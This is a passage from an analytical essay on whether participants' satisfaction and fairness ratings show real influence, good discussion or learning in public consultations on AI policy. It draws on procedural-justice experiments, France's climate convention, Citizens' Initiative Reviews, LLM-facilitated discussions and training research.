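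Cost may be the greater practical difficulty. Coglianese notes in his essay for The Regulatory Review that data on satisfaction are relatively easy to collect. Observers, fact-checkers and follow-up studies cost far more. The organisers of the GM debate had no money for a systematic evaluation and got one only because Rowe and colleagues offered to do it without payment. The evaluators received the organisers' list of objectives after the first workshop, and it included aims that nobody could measure, such as holding an "innovative" debate. Organisers can easily end up with only ratings, even if they agree in principle that ratings need support from other evidence.

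## Do ratings depend on real influence?

Experiments suggest that participants' ratings only partly reflect their real influence. People rate a process as fairer when they can speak, even if nothing they say can change the decision, and they probably rate it higher still when they see that what they said made a difference. An organiser that has only ratings may therefore be unable to tell whether participants' views counted.

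### Speaking before or after the decision

The best-known test is an experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley described in *Voice, control, and procedural justice* (1990). They gave 179 students some work and a goal for how much of it to finish. Some students could not comment on the goal. Others could comment only after the experimenter had set it, and were told that their views could not change it. The rest commented before the experimenter set the goal. The table shows how fair the students thought the procedure was and how much control they felt they had.

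| When students could comment | Fairness (out of 5) | Perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| After the decision | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Before the decision | 3.70 | 3.26 |

Students who commented too late to affect the goal still rated fairness 0.72 points higher than students who never commented. Students who commented in time rated it another 0.55 points higher. More than half of the total difference in fairness ratings therefore came from being able to comment at all, even without influence.

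Perceived control rose in much the same way. Students who had just been told that their views could change nothing still reported 0.84 points more control than those who never commented. Perhaps they didn't believe the experimenter, or took "control" to include having a say. A question about influence is still worth adding to surveys of AI consultations, but it may not fix them, because part of a high rating may reflect only that somebody listened.

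Lind, Kanfer and Earley also tested Thibaut and Walker's idea that people value voice because it gives them control. Perceived control explained some of the effect of voice on fairness ratings, but not all of it. Among students who felt equally in control, those who had commented still tended to give higher fairness ratings. This mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned students to procedures but could not randomly assign how much control they felt. A student who liked the experimenter, for example, might have given high ratings for both control and fairness.

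The evidence that real influence raises ratings has another weakness. Students who commented before the decision saw the experimenter lower the goal from 12 to 10. This showed them that speaking had worked, but it also left them with less to do than they had expected. Their higher ratings may reflect influence, relief at the easier goal, or the courtesy of being asked before the decision. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could have listened to some students and then kept the goal at 12 or raised it.

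No group in the experiment matched Meta's participants. Like the students who gave the highest ratings, Meta's participants spoke before any decision was announced, but when they filled in the survey they had not yet seen the company change anything.

These results are informative because they compare procedures. Suppose the chatbot company asks its four hundred participants the same fairness question and the average is 3.4. The company can't conclude that they had a moderate amount of influence just because 3.4 is about halfway between the averages for students who spoke too late and those who spoke in time. Participants might give the same score to a friendly, well-organised weekend that had no influence or to a badly organised one that changed the chatbot's rules. With a single forum, the company can't tell how much of the score came from how participants were heard and how much from what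 it did with their answers.

### How being asked raises expectations

People may also enjoy being heard because it makes them think they will get their way. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, tested this with a contest in which giving everyone a voice could not improve all their chances of winning.

In their first study, 129 students had five minutes to list unusual uses for a cardboard box. The experimenter said that a judge would pick the more creative half, who would each win $5. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas were more creative than other people's. The rest learned that the experimenter normally asked for such an explanation but would skip it this time, and wrote about their home town instead. Before anyone heard the results, the students estimated their chances and rated the fairness of the procedure.

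Students who had made their case were more confident of winning, by about 0.65 standard deviations, even though only half could win. They also thought the procedure fairer, rating it 6.88 out of 8 on average, compared with 6.48 among the others. But their confidence didn't explain their fairness ratings, as the correlation between the two was only 0.035.

The second study, with 355 people, added a group who heard nothing about a chance to explain their ideas. This was an important check, because refusing people something that others usually get might have lowered their expectations. People with a voice were again more confident than the others, including the new group. Hildreth and colleagues also measured how much participants felt that the experimenter valued and respected them. That feeling helped explain why people with a voice gave higher fairness ratings than people who were openly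 refused one. It did not explain the smaller difference between people with a voice and people who had heard nothing about one.

These results suggest that people on opposite sides of a question could all leave a forum more confident that the company will agree with them. In the chatbot forum, supporters and opponents of medical answers might each think they had made a persuasive case, and at least one side would be disappointed. The organiser could not detect this problem from the fairness ratings, because expectations and fairness were almost unrelated in the first study and only weakly related in the second. The organiser would have to ask participants separately what they thought the company would do. However, hearing the other side's arguments in a real forum may moderate participants' hopes in a way that writing a private appeal to a judge does not.

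Hildreth and colleagues also raise a doubt about the 1990 experiment. They cite later research finding that people who speak only after a decision often think they may still affect the result. If some of the students in 1990 thought so too, their ratings don't show how voice affects people who have no hope of influence. The practical problem for an organiser is much the same, because the ratings rose even though the students couldn't affect the result.

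People may consider a procedure fair if they have the chance to speak, even if they don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. A participant who says nothing could therefore rate a forum as highly as someone who speaks often, even though she gives the company nothing to act on.

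### A vote that participants always lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) went further and made sure every participant lost. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

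About half of the participants had already spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their opinions on work. About half saw a display of people who had given these interviews. The display placed each person on a scale by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal, and played recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Participants who saw it had to look at three people with different views before continuing. Some participants had both the interview and the display, some had only one, and some had neither.

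Everyone then saw a page announcing a decision that went against what they wanted, with a brief reason. The researchers selected which interviewees to show each participant so that most of them agreed with the decision. A supporter of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and learned that the proposal had failed, while an opponent saw a crowd that mostly favoured it and learned that it had passed. Fulay and colleagues chose this design because Brockner and Wiesenfeld had found that people scrutinise a procedure most closely when they dislike the outcome.

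The display raised participants' trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and their willingness to go along with the decision by 0.34 (90% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The AI interview had little effect on most measures of legitimacy, but it raised the feeling of being heard by 0.51 standard deviations. Participants' views had no influence on the results, so these gains can't be a response to real influence.

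Interviews with 22 participants show how convincing the display was. One person who had voted and seen the display said, "my vote counted just as much as everyone else". Another suspected that the percentages "were not real", but decided that they were after hearing their own recorded voice among the others. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had chosen them to produce a particular majority, so the suspicion was closer to the truth. Some people who had not seen the display complained of a "black box" or thought, correctly, that somebody had rigged the process, though they had less evidence of this than the people who trusted the result.

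An honest organiser could use the same display with a true majority, and hearing why other people disagree is a good reason to accept defeat in a real vote. But a company could also choose the recordings to suit a decision it had already made, and the ratings would rise in either case. Cohen's worry about employers who offer a voice to win loyalty therefore applies here too.

The display's effect of 0.71 on trust applies only to people who had not done the AI interview. Among those who had, the effect was 0.53 smaller, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview may have cared more about the process and so taken defeat harder. Participants in a typical AI consultation are more like the interviewed group, because they have already contributed a good deal before they see any result.

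The interview result, 0.51, could partly reflect who took part. The researchers interviewed one set of people and invited them back a week later, but recruited new people for the groups that had no interview. People who agree to record a long conversation and then return may differ from those who sign up for a single session, and the researchers' adjustments for age, income, politics and other characteristics might not capture the difference.

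The experiment's design has other limits. The researchers can't say whether trust rose because participants heard real voices, learned about other people's lives or saw how the crowd divided. The comparison was also undemanding, because people without the display were told little about why they lost. Nobody in the experiment won a vote or had any real influence, so it can't show how much higher trust would have been if participants had decided something. It does show that ratings can rise without influence, so a high rating doesn't prove that participants had any.

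### When a hearing makes people angrier

A hearing can also backfire by raising people's hopes. If the result is still bad, they may be more dissatisfied than people whom nobody asked. Psychologists call this the frustration effect, and research on it bears the name of Robert Folger, whose *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977) examined how voice combines with improvement in people's outcomes. Someone who never had a chance to object can blame the decision-maker's ignorance, but someone who explained the problem in detail and saw no change may conclude that the decision-maker understood and didn't care.

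Researchers disagree about how much weight these findings deserve. *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, 1996) reviewed conflicting results that had cast doubt on the role of voice. Most psychologists have regarded negative effects of voice as rare. One possible reason is that the students who spoke too late in the 1990 experiment had heard beforehand that speaking would make no difference, so they had little hope to lose. An organiser that implies more influence than it intends to give runs a greater risk of these negative effects.

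Researchers call it pseudo-voice when a manager asks for employees' opinions without intending to consider them. In one survey, 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution reported how much opportunity they had to speak, how far their manager disregarded their input, and how often they offered ideas. On average, employees with more opportunity to speak offered more ideas, but this relationship was weaker among those who felt more disregarded. Within the usual range of answers, it faded but didn't reverse. Employees who offered fewer ideas also reported more conflict in their teams. Because the survey took place at one time, it can't show that being ignored made people offer fewer ideas.

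The same survey compared employees' answers with those of 14 managers. On a seven-point scale, managers rated the level of disregard at 2.50 and employees rated it at 2.08, so employees apparently thought managers listened to them slightly more than the managers thought they did. The difference is small and there were few managers, but like the experiments, it suggests that people overestimate the effect of being heard.

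Frustration and pseudo-voice are therefore consistent with the finding that ratings can rise without influence, but they suggest that the rise depends on what participants know. A participant who never learns that the company ignored the recommendations has no reason to be frustrated, and she will go on rating the event as she did at the end of the weekend.

### Grading the government's response in France

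France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate shows what can happen when participants rate a sponsor after it has responded. In October 2019, 150 citizens chosen by lot began to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. According to the French think tank Terra Nova (2020), President Emmanuel Macron had promised from the start to submit their most fully developed proposals "sans filtre" (unfiltered) to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. This was a much stronger commitment than Meta's promise to let findings inform its decisions.

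The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146. By their last meeting, in February 2021, the members could see what the government had done. Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site, reports the marks out of 10 that the 120 members present gave.

| What members rated | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Government decisions as a way of approaching the 2030 target | 2.5 |
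| Government's response on housing | 3.4 |
| Government's response on governance | 4.1 |
| Proposed change to the constitution | 6.1 |
| Usefulness of the convention in fighting climate change | 6.0 |
| Citizens' conventions as a way of improving French democracy | 7.7 |

None of the six groups of proposals reached 5. Natura Sciences gives the overall mark for the government's response as 3.3, while an English report on the news website Modern Ghana gives 3.7. With either figure, the overall average would have been below 5 even if the 30 absent members had all attended and given it 10.

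In the same session, the members rated citizens' conventions 7.7 and the government's response to their own convention less than half that, so they were not just expressing a general mood in every answer. If the organisers had asked only whether such conventions were worthwhile, they could have published an accurate score, very similar to those of Meta's forums, without revealing that members thought the government had failed them.

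Public Deliberation's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* reports that some members regretted trusting the government and voting against putting most of their proposals to a referendum. Their expectation of influence had shaped that vote. Yet Tournus (2022), who analysed questionnaires that convention members filled in, reports that members had only moderate confidence that the government would take account of their proposals.

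A mark of 3.3 does not show that members had a third of the influence they deserved. The government counted 75 measures as in force and another 71 as on the way. An independent analysis, LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and that the convention's impact was greater than people generally assumed. These counts depend partly on how one treats weakened proposals. For example, the convention wanted to make "ecocide", severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government proposed a lesser offence. Members gave that response a mark of 2.7.

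Adopting a fifth of the recommendations is a good response by the standards of AI consultations such as Meta's 2024 forum. The French members were judging the government against an unusually generous promise and a demanding target, so an organiser that promised less might receive higher ratings while giving participants less influence. Ratings of a sponsor's response therefore measure whether it met participants' expectations, and they can't be reliably compared across consultations unless the sponsors made similar promises.

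Even the marks that convention members gave in February 2021 partly reflected what they hoped the government would do. Their highest mark for any of the government's decisions, 6.1, went to the plan to put environmental protection in the constitution, on which Macron had proposed a referendum. Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021) reports that the prime minister abandoned the bill in July, which also ended the plan for a referendum. The convention had held its final vote more than four months earlier, so members had given their highest mark to a plan the government never carried out.

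### Members who have time to find out

Participants in a permanent body can see what happens to their advice, and their ratings seem to reflect what they see. López García (2017), in *Mediation Styles and Participants' Perception of Success in Consultative Councils*, surveyed 20 members of two councils that advised the city government of Guadalajara, Mexico, which could ignore their advice. Members thought the councils were better at informing officials than at changing what officials did. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.9 for how well the councils revealed what users of public services wanted, but 3.2 for making policies more effective and 3.1 for preventing policy failures.

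A single question about the councils' success would have hidden this difference. Most people at the British meetings on genetically modified crops likewise said they'd had their say but doubted that the government would listen. Participants can recognise weak influence, at least when the questionnaire separates influence from being heard and they have some reason to be suspicious.

However, the two councils had the same formal powers but very different ratings. Members of one gave it an overall average of 4.05 for success, and members of the other gave theirs 3.25. The council with the higher score had a chair who was an expert in its subject and steered discussions more firmly towards decisions. Formal power can't explain the difference, but López García can't establish that the chair does, because the study included only ten members from each council and the councils dealt with different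 policy subjects. Guadalajara had also created councils whose decisions the authorities were obliged to follow, but none of them was operating at the time. A process that is binding on paper may not give participants real influence, so its ratings would need the same scrutiny as ratings of a consultation.

### Efficacy before and after

If a consultation shows people whether those in power listen, it should affect how they see their place in public life. Their internal and external efficacy could easily move in different directions. A participant who finds she can follow a technical briefing and argue with an expert should gain internal efficacy, whatever the organiser does next. Her external efficacy, the belief that those in power respond to people like her, should depend on how the organiser responds.

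Prosseda (2007), in *Synchronous Online Citizen Panels*, examined trust, efficacy and satisfaction in six volunteer panels that met online in North Carolina in 2003. Members discussed a complex policy issue, mainly by typing to one another in real time, and tried to agree on recommendations. Trust grew during the discussions, and what Prosseda calls group efficacy improved significantly. Group efficacy is presumably closer to confidence in what ordinary people can do together than to a belief that officials will respond. Members' comments showed doubts that the forum would have any effect on decision-makers.

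Members were mildly satisfied overall, but their satisfaction was not significantly related to the changes in trust or efficacy. People who had used chat rooms before tended to be more satisfied than other members of their group, so some of the satisfaction scores may have reflected how comfortable people were with the software. With only six panels, a real but modest relationship could have gone undetected. Still, the result does not support treating a good satisfaction score as a sign that participants now feel more capable or better represented.

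The increase in efficacy is also hard to attribute to influence, since the panelists doubted they had any. More plausibly, people gained confidence from completing a difficult task together. Similarly, more participants in the collective dialogues on chatbot policy came to believe that the public had useful insights, although no company had agreed to adopt their policies.

A change in external efficacy would be more informative about the sponsor, but the timing of the second measurement matters a great deal. Suppose the chatbot company asks participants before the forum how far it responds to people like them, and the average is 4 out of 10. On the last day it is 6. Three months later the company rejects the main recommendation without explanation, and the average falls to 3. A report that used only the first two surveys would describe a gain of two points, even though the average ended one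 point lower than it was before the forum.

### When to ask

Most consultations end before the organiser has decided anything. The last day is the best time to ask participants whether they spoke, how others treated them and whether they understood the briefing, because they still remember. But if they rate their influence on the eventual decision then, the ratings reflect how much influence they hope to have, and the experiments suggest that taking part may itself have raised that hope.

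To learn more, an organiser would have to ask the questions again after it has made its decision and told participants what it did. This takes little work if it has kept their contact details. Some people won't reply, and those who felt cheated might be either the most or the least likely to. The organiser should therefore compare the later answers with what the same people said on the last day. Suppose 250 of the 400 participants in the chatbot forum reply and give an average rating of 7. Their ratings have fallen if those 250 averaged 8 on the last day and risen if they averaged 6, whatever ratings the other 150 gave.

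Later ratings are biased too, because by then people know whether they got what they wanted. In their second study, Hildreth and colleagues told participants at random that they had won or lost, without anyone judging their ideas, and then asked about the experience. Winners gave an average rating of 6.17 out of 8 and losers 5.51. That difference of 0.66 was about twice the difference between people who had a voice and people the experimenter had refused one.

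The same thing could happen in the chatbot forum. Suppose the company had decided before the weekend to allow medical answers, and announces the rule a month later. Participants who argued for the rule may conclude that the company listened to them and raise their ratings of influence, while those who argued against it may conclude that they were ignored. Both groups would be judging their influence by whether they liked the result, when in fact they had none. To avoid this, the company would have to tell participants when it made the decision and what, if anything, it changed after hearing them, before asking how much their input had mattered.

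## Do ratings track good discussion and learning?

A consultation that changes no policy can still be a good discussion, in which people examine the evidence, weigh both sides and give one another a fair hearing. Most of the evidence that participants rate good discussions above bad ones comes from questionnaires that ask the same people about both the discussion and its results. When researchers have compared ratings with a transcript or a knowledge test, the two have matched much less closely.

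### Fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews

After Oregon made its Citizens' Initiative Review permanent, organisers tried the method in four other states. Between 2010 and 2018, researchers surveyed 318 panelists at fifteen reviews of ballot measures, on topics ranging from rent control to the labelling of genetically modified food. More than 98% of panelists responded.

Panelists rated two aspects of the discussion on scales from 1 to 5. For analytic rigour, they judged at the end how well the review had weighed the arguments and considered the values on each side. For democratic quality, they reported every day whether they'd had enough chance to speak, how often others treated them with respect, how often they considered opposing views, and how often they had trouble following. The table shows how much higher the outcomes tended to be when a panelist's rating was one point higher.

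| Rating one point higher | Satisfaction | Feeling of having learned enough | Change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic rigour | +0.48 | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| Democratic quality | +0.53 | +0.45 | +0.21 |

Panelists who thought well of the discussion were clearly more satisfied and more confident that they had learned enough to decide. Neither figure for opinion change is distinguishable from zero. The researchers' model, which also included party and gender, accounted for 38% of the variation in satisfaction but only 1% of the variation in opinion change.

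The researchers conclude that rigorous and respectful discussion leads to satisfaction and learning. But they measured learning by what panelists thought they had learned, and ratings did not reliably rise with improvements to the process that outsiders could see. Panelists at the five-day reviews reported more opinion change than those at the shorter ones (1.42 points against 1.12) and were more confident that they had learned enough, but their satisfaction and their ratings of rigour were not reliably higher. Panelists also did not give higher ratings at Oregon's official reviews, whose statements went to every voter, than at unofficial trials with no dependable way to reach voters. These comparisons are rough, because all the five-day reviews took place in the first three years.

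### Why answers on the same form agree

Two answers from the same person can correlate even when neither is accurate. Suppose that everyone in the chatbot forum has exactly the same discussion and learns nothing from it. Each person's rating of the discussion is 8, plus or minus a personal leaning, plus or minus a random slip. The leaning might come from a good mood, a liking for the moderator or a habit of choosing high numbers. Each person's rating of how much they learned has the same leaning and a new slip of similar size. The correlation between the two ratings is then:

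variance of the leaning ÷ (variance of the leaning + variance of the slips)

If participants' general leanings toward high or low ratings vary as much as their random slips on each question, the correlation between their ratings of the discussion and of their own learning is 0.5. A researcher who had only the questionnaires might conclude that better discussion had led to more learning, although every discussion was identical and nobody learned anything.

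In the fifteen reviews, researchers asked panelists about democratic quality every day, so a bad mood on the last day could not affect earlier answers. Daily questions could not remove lasting habits, however, such as always choosing the top of the scale. Panelists at the same review also heard the same witnesses, so their disagreements about its rigour largely reflected differences between the panelists or their small groups. To learn whether better reviews get better ratings, researchers would have to compare whole reviews. With only fifteen, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

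Participants may also be poor judges of how thoroughly they examined the evidence. In laboratory experiments, group members tend to discuss what they all know and leave out what only one of them knows. The group can then make a bad decision without anyone noticing that information was missing. Briefings and expert witnesses should reduce this problem in a real forum.

Outside experts do not necessarily judge a discussion better than its participants do. In an earlier study, John Gastil and colleagues found that participants' ratings of a discussion predicted how far the group's views converged, while experts' coding of it did not. This suggests that participants were the better judges, although views can converge because of social pressure as well as good argument.

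### Who spoke and who felt heard

Transcripts are useful for checking whether a discussion was as equal as participants say. Mannarini and Fedi (2018), in *Using Quali-Quantitative Indicators for Assessing the Quality of Citizen Participation*, studied three citizens' juries in Italy. Two met in Turin for two days each to discuss devolution, the transfer of powers to the regions. The third met for six days in the Tuscan town of Castelfranco to discuss a proposed biomass plant. The researchers coded 2,133 speaking turns and interviewed 27 jurors who agreed to a follow-up.

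Jurors took an average of 5.9 turns per session, but some spoke only once. In the interviews, they recognised that a few people had talked much more than others and attributed this to personality or knowledge of the subject. They still considered the process democratic and felt free to give their opinions. The imbalance also showed in the questionnaires, where Castelfranco's jurors reported significantly more domination by other members than Turin's did.

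The jurors therefore had the facts roughly right, but they didn't think fairness required everyone to speak equally. That is reasonable, because a person who prefers to listen has not necessarily been silenced. Their approval is weaker evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Almost no speaking turns introduced a new argument or perspective, and jurors said they had learned mainly from the experts. Someone who enjoyed such a jury might rate the discussion highly even though they had learned mostly from the lectures.

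*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in a controlled experiment. In the larger of its two studies, 675 people in groups of three held five-minute text discussions about dividing real money among charities. Each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI system that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI system that mostly asked questions, for example when the group agreed without giving reasons.

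| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Participants' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

When participants compared the three discussions at the end, they preferred the ones with AI, and nearly 200 of them said this was because the AI had included everyone. Yet when the AI was present, people wrote slightly less, did not contribute more equally, and did not reach significantly more agreement in their groups. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

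The "illusion of inclusion" is weaker than the phrase suggests. Participants mentioned the AI's recaps and useful questions more often than inclusion, and straight after each discussion they reported feeling no more heard with the AI than without it. Counting messages also misses some kinds of inclusion. A quiet participant can gain influence without writing more if the AI repeats her suggestion and the others take it up.

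The other study, which compared three AI models as facilitators, shows more clearly how much the results depend on what participants are asked. Participants liked Claude Haiku least, but they wrote the most in its discussions, and their average rating for feeling heard was 4.3, compared with 4.1 for each of the other two models. Those differences are small relative to the spread of the answers. Even so, an organiser who asked only which facilitator participants preferred would have chosen one with which they wrote less.

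The AI also affected where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. The shift does not prove that the decisions were worse, because there is no correct share for a charity and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Participants could hardly have reported the shift, since no group could see what it would have decided without the AI. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in every condition.

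### Testing what people learned

Participants' learning is easier to check than the quality of their reasoning, because an organiser can give them a test. In *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people in four US areas either to discuss the role of medical evidence in treatment decisions or only to read about it. Everyone received the same basic reading and answered seven factual questions before and after.

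The average score rose from 39.8% to 47.9% among people who only read, and from 38.3% to 50.6% among those who also took part in discussions. As Carman and colleagues point out, the discussions raised the gain by about half. That increase was 4.2 percentage points, which is less than a third of one question. Only the discussion participants rated the experience, and the researchers had assigned them to one of four formats.

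| Format | Hours | Rise in test score (points) | Perceived effect on opinions (1 to 4) | Perceived value (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 | 8.1 | Not asked | Not asked |
| One meeting | 2 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Four online sessions | 5 | 10.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Two meetings, with online discussion between | 6 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Citizens' panel | 20 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The ratings were somewhat related to learning. The online sessions came last among the four formats on all three measures, and no format did better than the citizens' panel on any of them. But participants rated the two-meeting format as highly for value as the panel, even though their scores rose by a third less. People in the online sessions rated the event 3.5 out of 4, though they did not learn significantly more than people who had read at home for an hour.

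Participants had no way of knowing this, because they could notice that they had learned something but not how much they would have learned from the reading alone. They may also have valued the online sessions for other reasons, such as hearing from people unlike themselves. Four averages are too few to show how closely ratings follow learning. The comparison between formats is also less reliable than the comparison with reading, because people could rule out formats that did not suit them.

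US participants in Meta's 2025 wearables forum also took a test, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the results for each question. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. For "hallucination", the term for a language model's confident false statements, it rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. Participants improved less on questions about how the technology works. The share who answered correctly rose from 40.0% to 47.2% on how AI models learn, and from 12.0% to 13.4% on what kind of data language models use. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

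The last result matters because participants were also discussing whether to share their own data for AI development. The question itself may partly explain the result, since people guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time. A tempting wrong answer may have misled participants, or the question may have required more than one choice.

Of the same participants, 87% called the event valuable. If everyone answered both questions, at least 73% valued the event and got the question about data wrong. These answers are consistent, because nobody had asked participants to rate their knowledge of training data. But Meta could not use the 87% to show that participants' views on data sharing were well informed. Some of the improvement on the test may also come from seeing the same questions twice, because Stanford surveyed a control group before and after the forum but compared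 it with participants only on demographics and initial opinions.

### Learning and changing one's mind

People can also report learning when nobody has told them anything new. In the experiment where every vote went against the participant, Fulay and colleagues asked people how much they had learned about the topics. Showing people others' recorded experiences raised reported learning by 0.93 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.23). The AI interview, which only asked people about their own lives and opinions, raised it by 0.47.

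Fulay and colleagues suggest that people learned by reflecting on their beliefs. This is plausible, since someone who has never had to explain her opinion of the minimum wage may work out what it is by talking for 45 minutes. But by the researchers' estimates, people who had both the display and the interview reported about 0.68 standard deviations more learning than people who had neither, a smaller increase than with the display alone. Unless the interview made people learn less from the display, their answers must have reflected something besides learning. Disappointment at losing may have affected these answers, as it may have affected people's trust. A short factual test would have helped to separate these explanations.

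The display had no meaningful effect on people's support for the three policies (0.10 standard deviations, 90% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.28) or on how certain they were. The learning they reported could still have been real, because people can come to understand each other better without changing their views. One participant said that knowing someone's background "helped me understand why they feel that way, but I still disagree".

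The weak link between ratings and opinion change in the fifteen reviews is only weak evidence against the ratings, because opinion change is an unreliable sign of learning. A panelist may hear the best case against her position and find her own side stronger. She may also change her mind for bad reasons, such as wanting to fit in. In Castelfranco, fewer than half the jurors opposed the biomass plant at first and 38% had no definite opinion, but nearly all of them opposed it by the end. They credited the experts. They also reported slightly more pressure to conform than the Turin juries did, though that difference could be chance. Either good evidence or group pressure could explain the change in their opinions.

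People also report changes in their own opinions unreliably. At most of the fifteen reviews, researchers had to ask panelists afterwards what they had thought before, because the organisers did not want them to take a position too early. In 2014 the researchers could ask in advance, and they found significantly more change. Panelists who answered from memory were more likely to say that they had started out undecided, which made the change look smaller. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people apparently overstated the change instead. Those who saw the display were more likely to say that their views had shifted, but their actual support did not change meaningfully. Both errors support Muhlberger's advice to ask the same question before and after a forum.

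### What training courses show

Employers have faced this problem for much longer, because they routinely ask staff to rate training courses. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites a mid-1990s survey which found that companies collected such ratings for over 90% of courses. They tested learning in about a third and checked behaviour at work in about a tenth.

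Alliger and colleagues combined the results of 34 studies and separated trainees' ratings of how much they liked a course from their ratings of how useful they thought it would be. Ratings of usefulness were more closely related to learning and to later performance at work. Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions*, later found no difference in how well the two kinds of rating predicted learning. The later result weakens the earlier one as a reason to ask forum participants what they can now explain or do, instead of whether they enjoyed the weekend.

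In the later analysis, the best predictor of trainees' ratings was the instructor's style, with a correlation of 0.66, followed by human interaction at 0.56. Higher ratings were also associated with gains in motivation and, less strongly, in trainees' confidence in their own abilities, which is close to internal efficacy. According to QIC-WD's *Umbrella Summary Trainee Reactions*, a guide to this research for child welfare agencies, ratings are only modestly related to what people know immediately after a course and unrelated to what they know later.

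In *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) found that training had nearly the same average effect on ratings (0.60 standard deviations) as on learning (0.63). These averages don't show whether the courses people liked best were also the ones that taught them most. Arthur and colleagues saw little reason to think that liking a course shows how much someone learned.

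If consultations work the same way, a high rating for the chatbot forum would reflect the moderators and the other participants more than what people learned. It might also mean that participants left more willing to take part in public life, which some organisers would consider a success. The comparison is limited because questions about AI norms, unlike those in most courses, often have no right answers. Training research therefore provides little evidence about whether ratings reflect how well people reasoned about values.

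### Evidence that would settle the matter

To find out whether better discussions get better ratings, researchers would need transcripts, knowledge tests and ratings from many consultations. Coders who had not seen the ratings would score each transcript on criteria such as whether people gave reasons, answered objections and used evidence accurately. Participants would take the same test before and after the consultation, and so would a group that only read the briefing. Researchers could then calculate how closely a consultation's average rating followed its scores for discussion and learning. If the true correlation were 0.3, they would need about 85 consultations for an 80% chance of detecting it.

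Testing whether ratings track the quality of discussion would also require some bad discussions. Carman and colleagues convened 76 groups, which is nearly enough for such a test, but the group a person belonged to generally explained less than 2% of the variation in outcomes, and ratings can't track differences in quality among groups that hardly differ. A useful sample would include forums with confusing briefings, weak moderators or one-sided experts, but organisers have little reason to publish data from those.

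Stanford already has test answers, event ratings and transcripts from the wearables forum, so it could start by checking whether the participants who rated the event most highly also improved most on the test. This could show whether a person's rating reflects how much they learned, though data from one forum can't show whether better forums get better ratings.

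## Why scores run high and what comparison groups add

A consultation can get a high average rating because it was good, but also because of which participants stayed to rate it, how the organiser asked and what numbers were on the scale. Readers can't separate these causes from a single average. Comparing the ratings of different processes removes the effects of some of them.

### Who is there to answer

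Kübler and Rochat (2024), in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, report that usually well below 10% of people invited to a citizens' assembly respond positively at first. They also surveyed 2,710 residents of three Swiss communities where any citizen may attend the local assembly and vote. People who almost always went were less inclined than people who never went to criticise the assemblies as poorly attended and unrepresentative (3.3 against 3.9 on a six-point scale). They were also less uneasy about conflict and more confident that they understood politics. If similar people accept invitations to forums on AI, many of them will like the idea of a forum before it starts.

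Some of the Swiss evidence points the other way. Regular attenders trusted the local government no more than people who stayed away, so people can like assemblies without feeling goodwill towards the authority that runs them. Attending may also have improved people's opinion of assemblies. Only 30% of the residents contacted returned the questionnaire, so even a study that included people who don't attend missed most of them.

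Organisers often match participants to the census by age, sex and education, but this doesn't make them typical in other ways. In an Austrian field experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (*Representative Personalities?*, 2024) found that people who joined an assembly after a standard invitation differed from the population in locus of control, the extent to which people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. That trait could easily affect how participants rate their influence, whatever the organiser does with their recommendations.

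More people drop out after the first invitation. A Finnish experiment on immigration started with a population of 12,000 and ended with 207 participants. *Who will not deliberate* (Karjalainen and Rapeli, 2015) reports that age and life situation were the main predictors of who dropped out, but that opposition to immigration and reluctance to face conflicting opinions also played an important role. If the organisers had asked the remaining 207 whether the discussion was balanced, they would have heard too little from the people most likely to say no. Ratings of public input on AI could similarly underrepresent people who distrust AI companies. Of the people Stanford invited to Meta's 2023 forum, 61% did not become participants, and none of them rated it.

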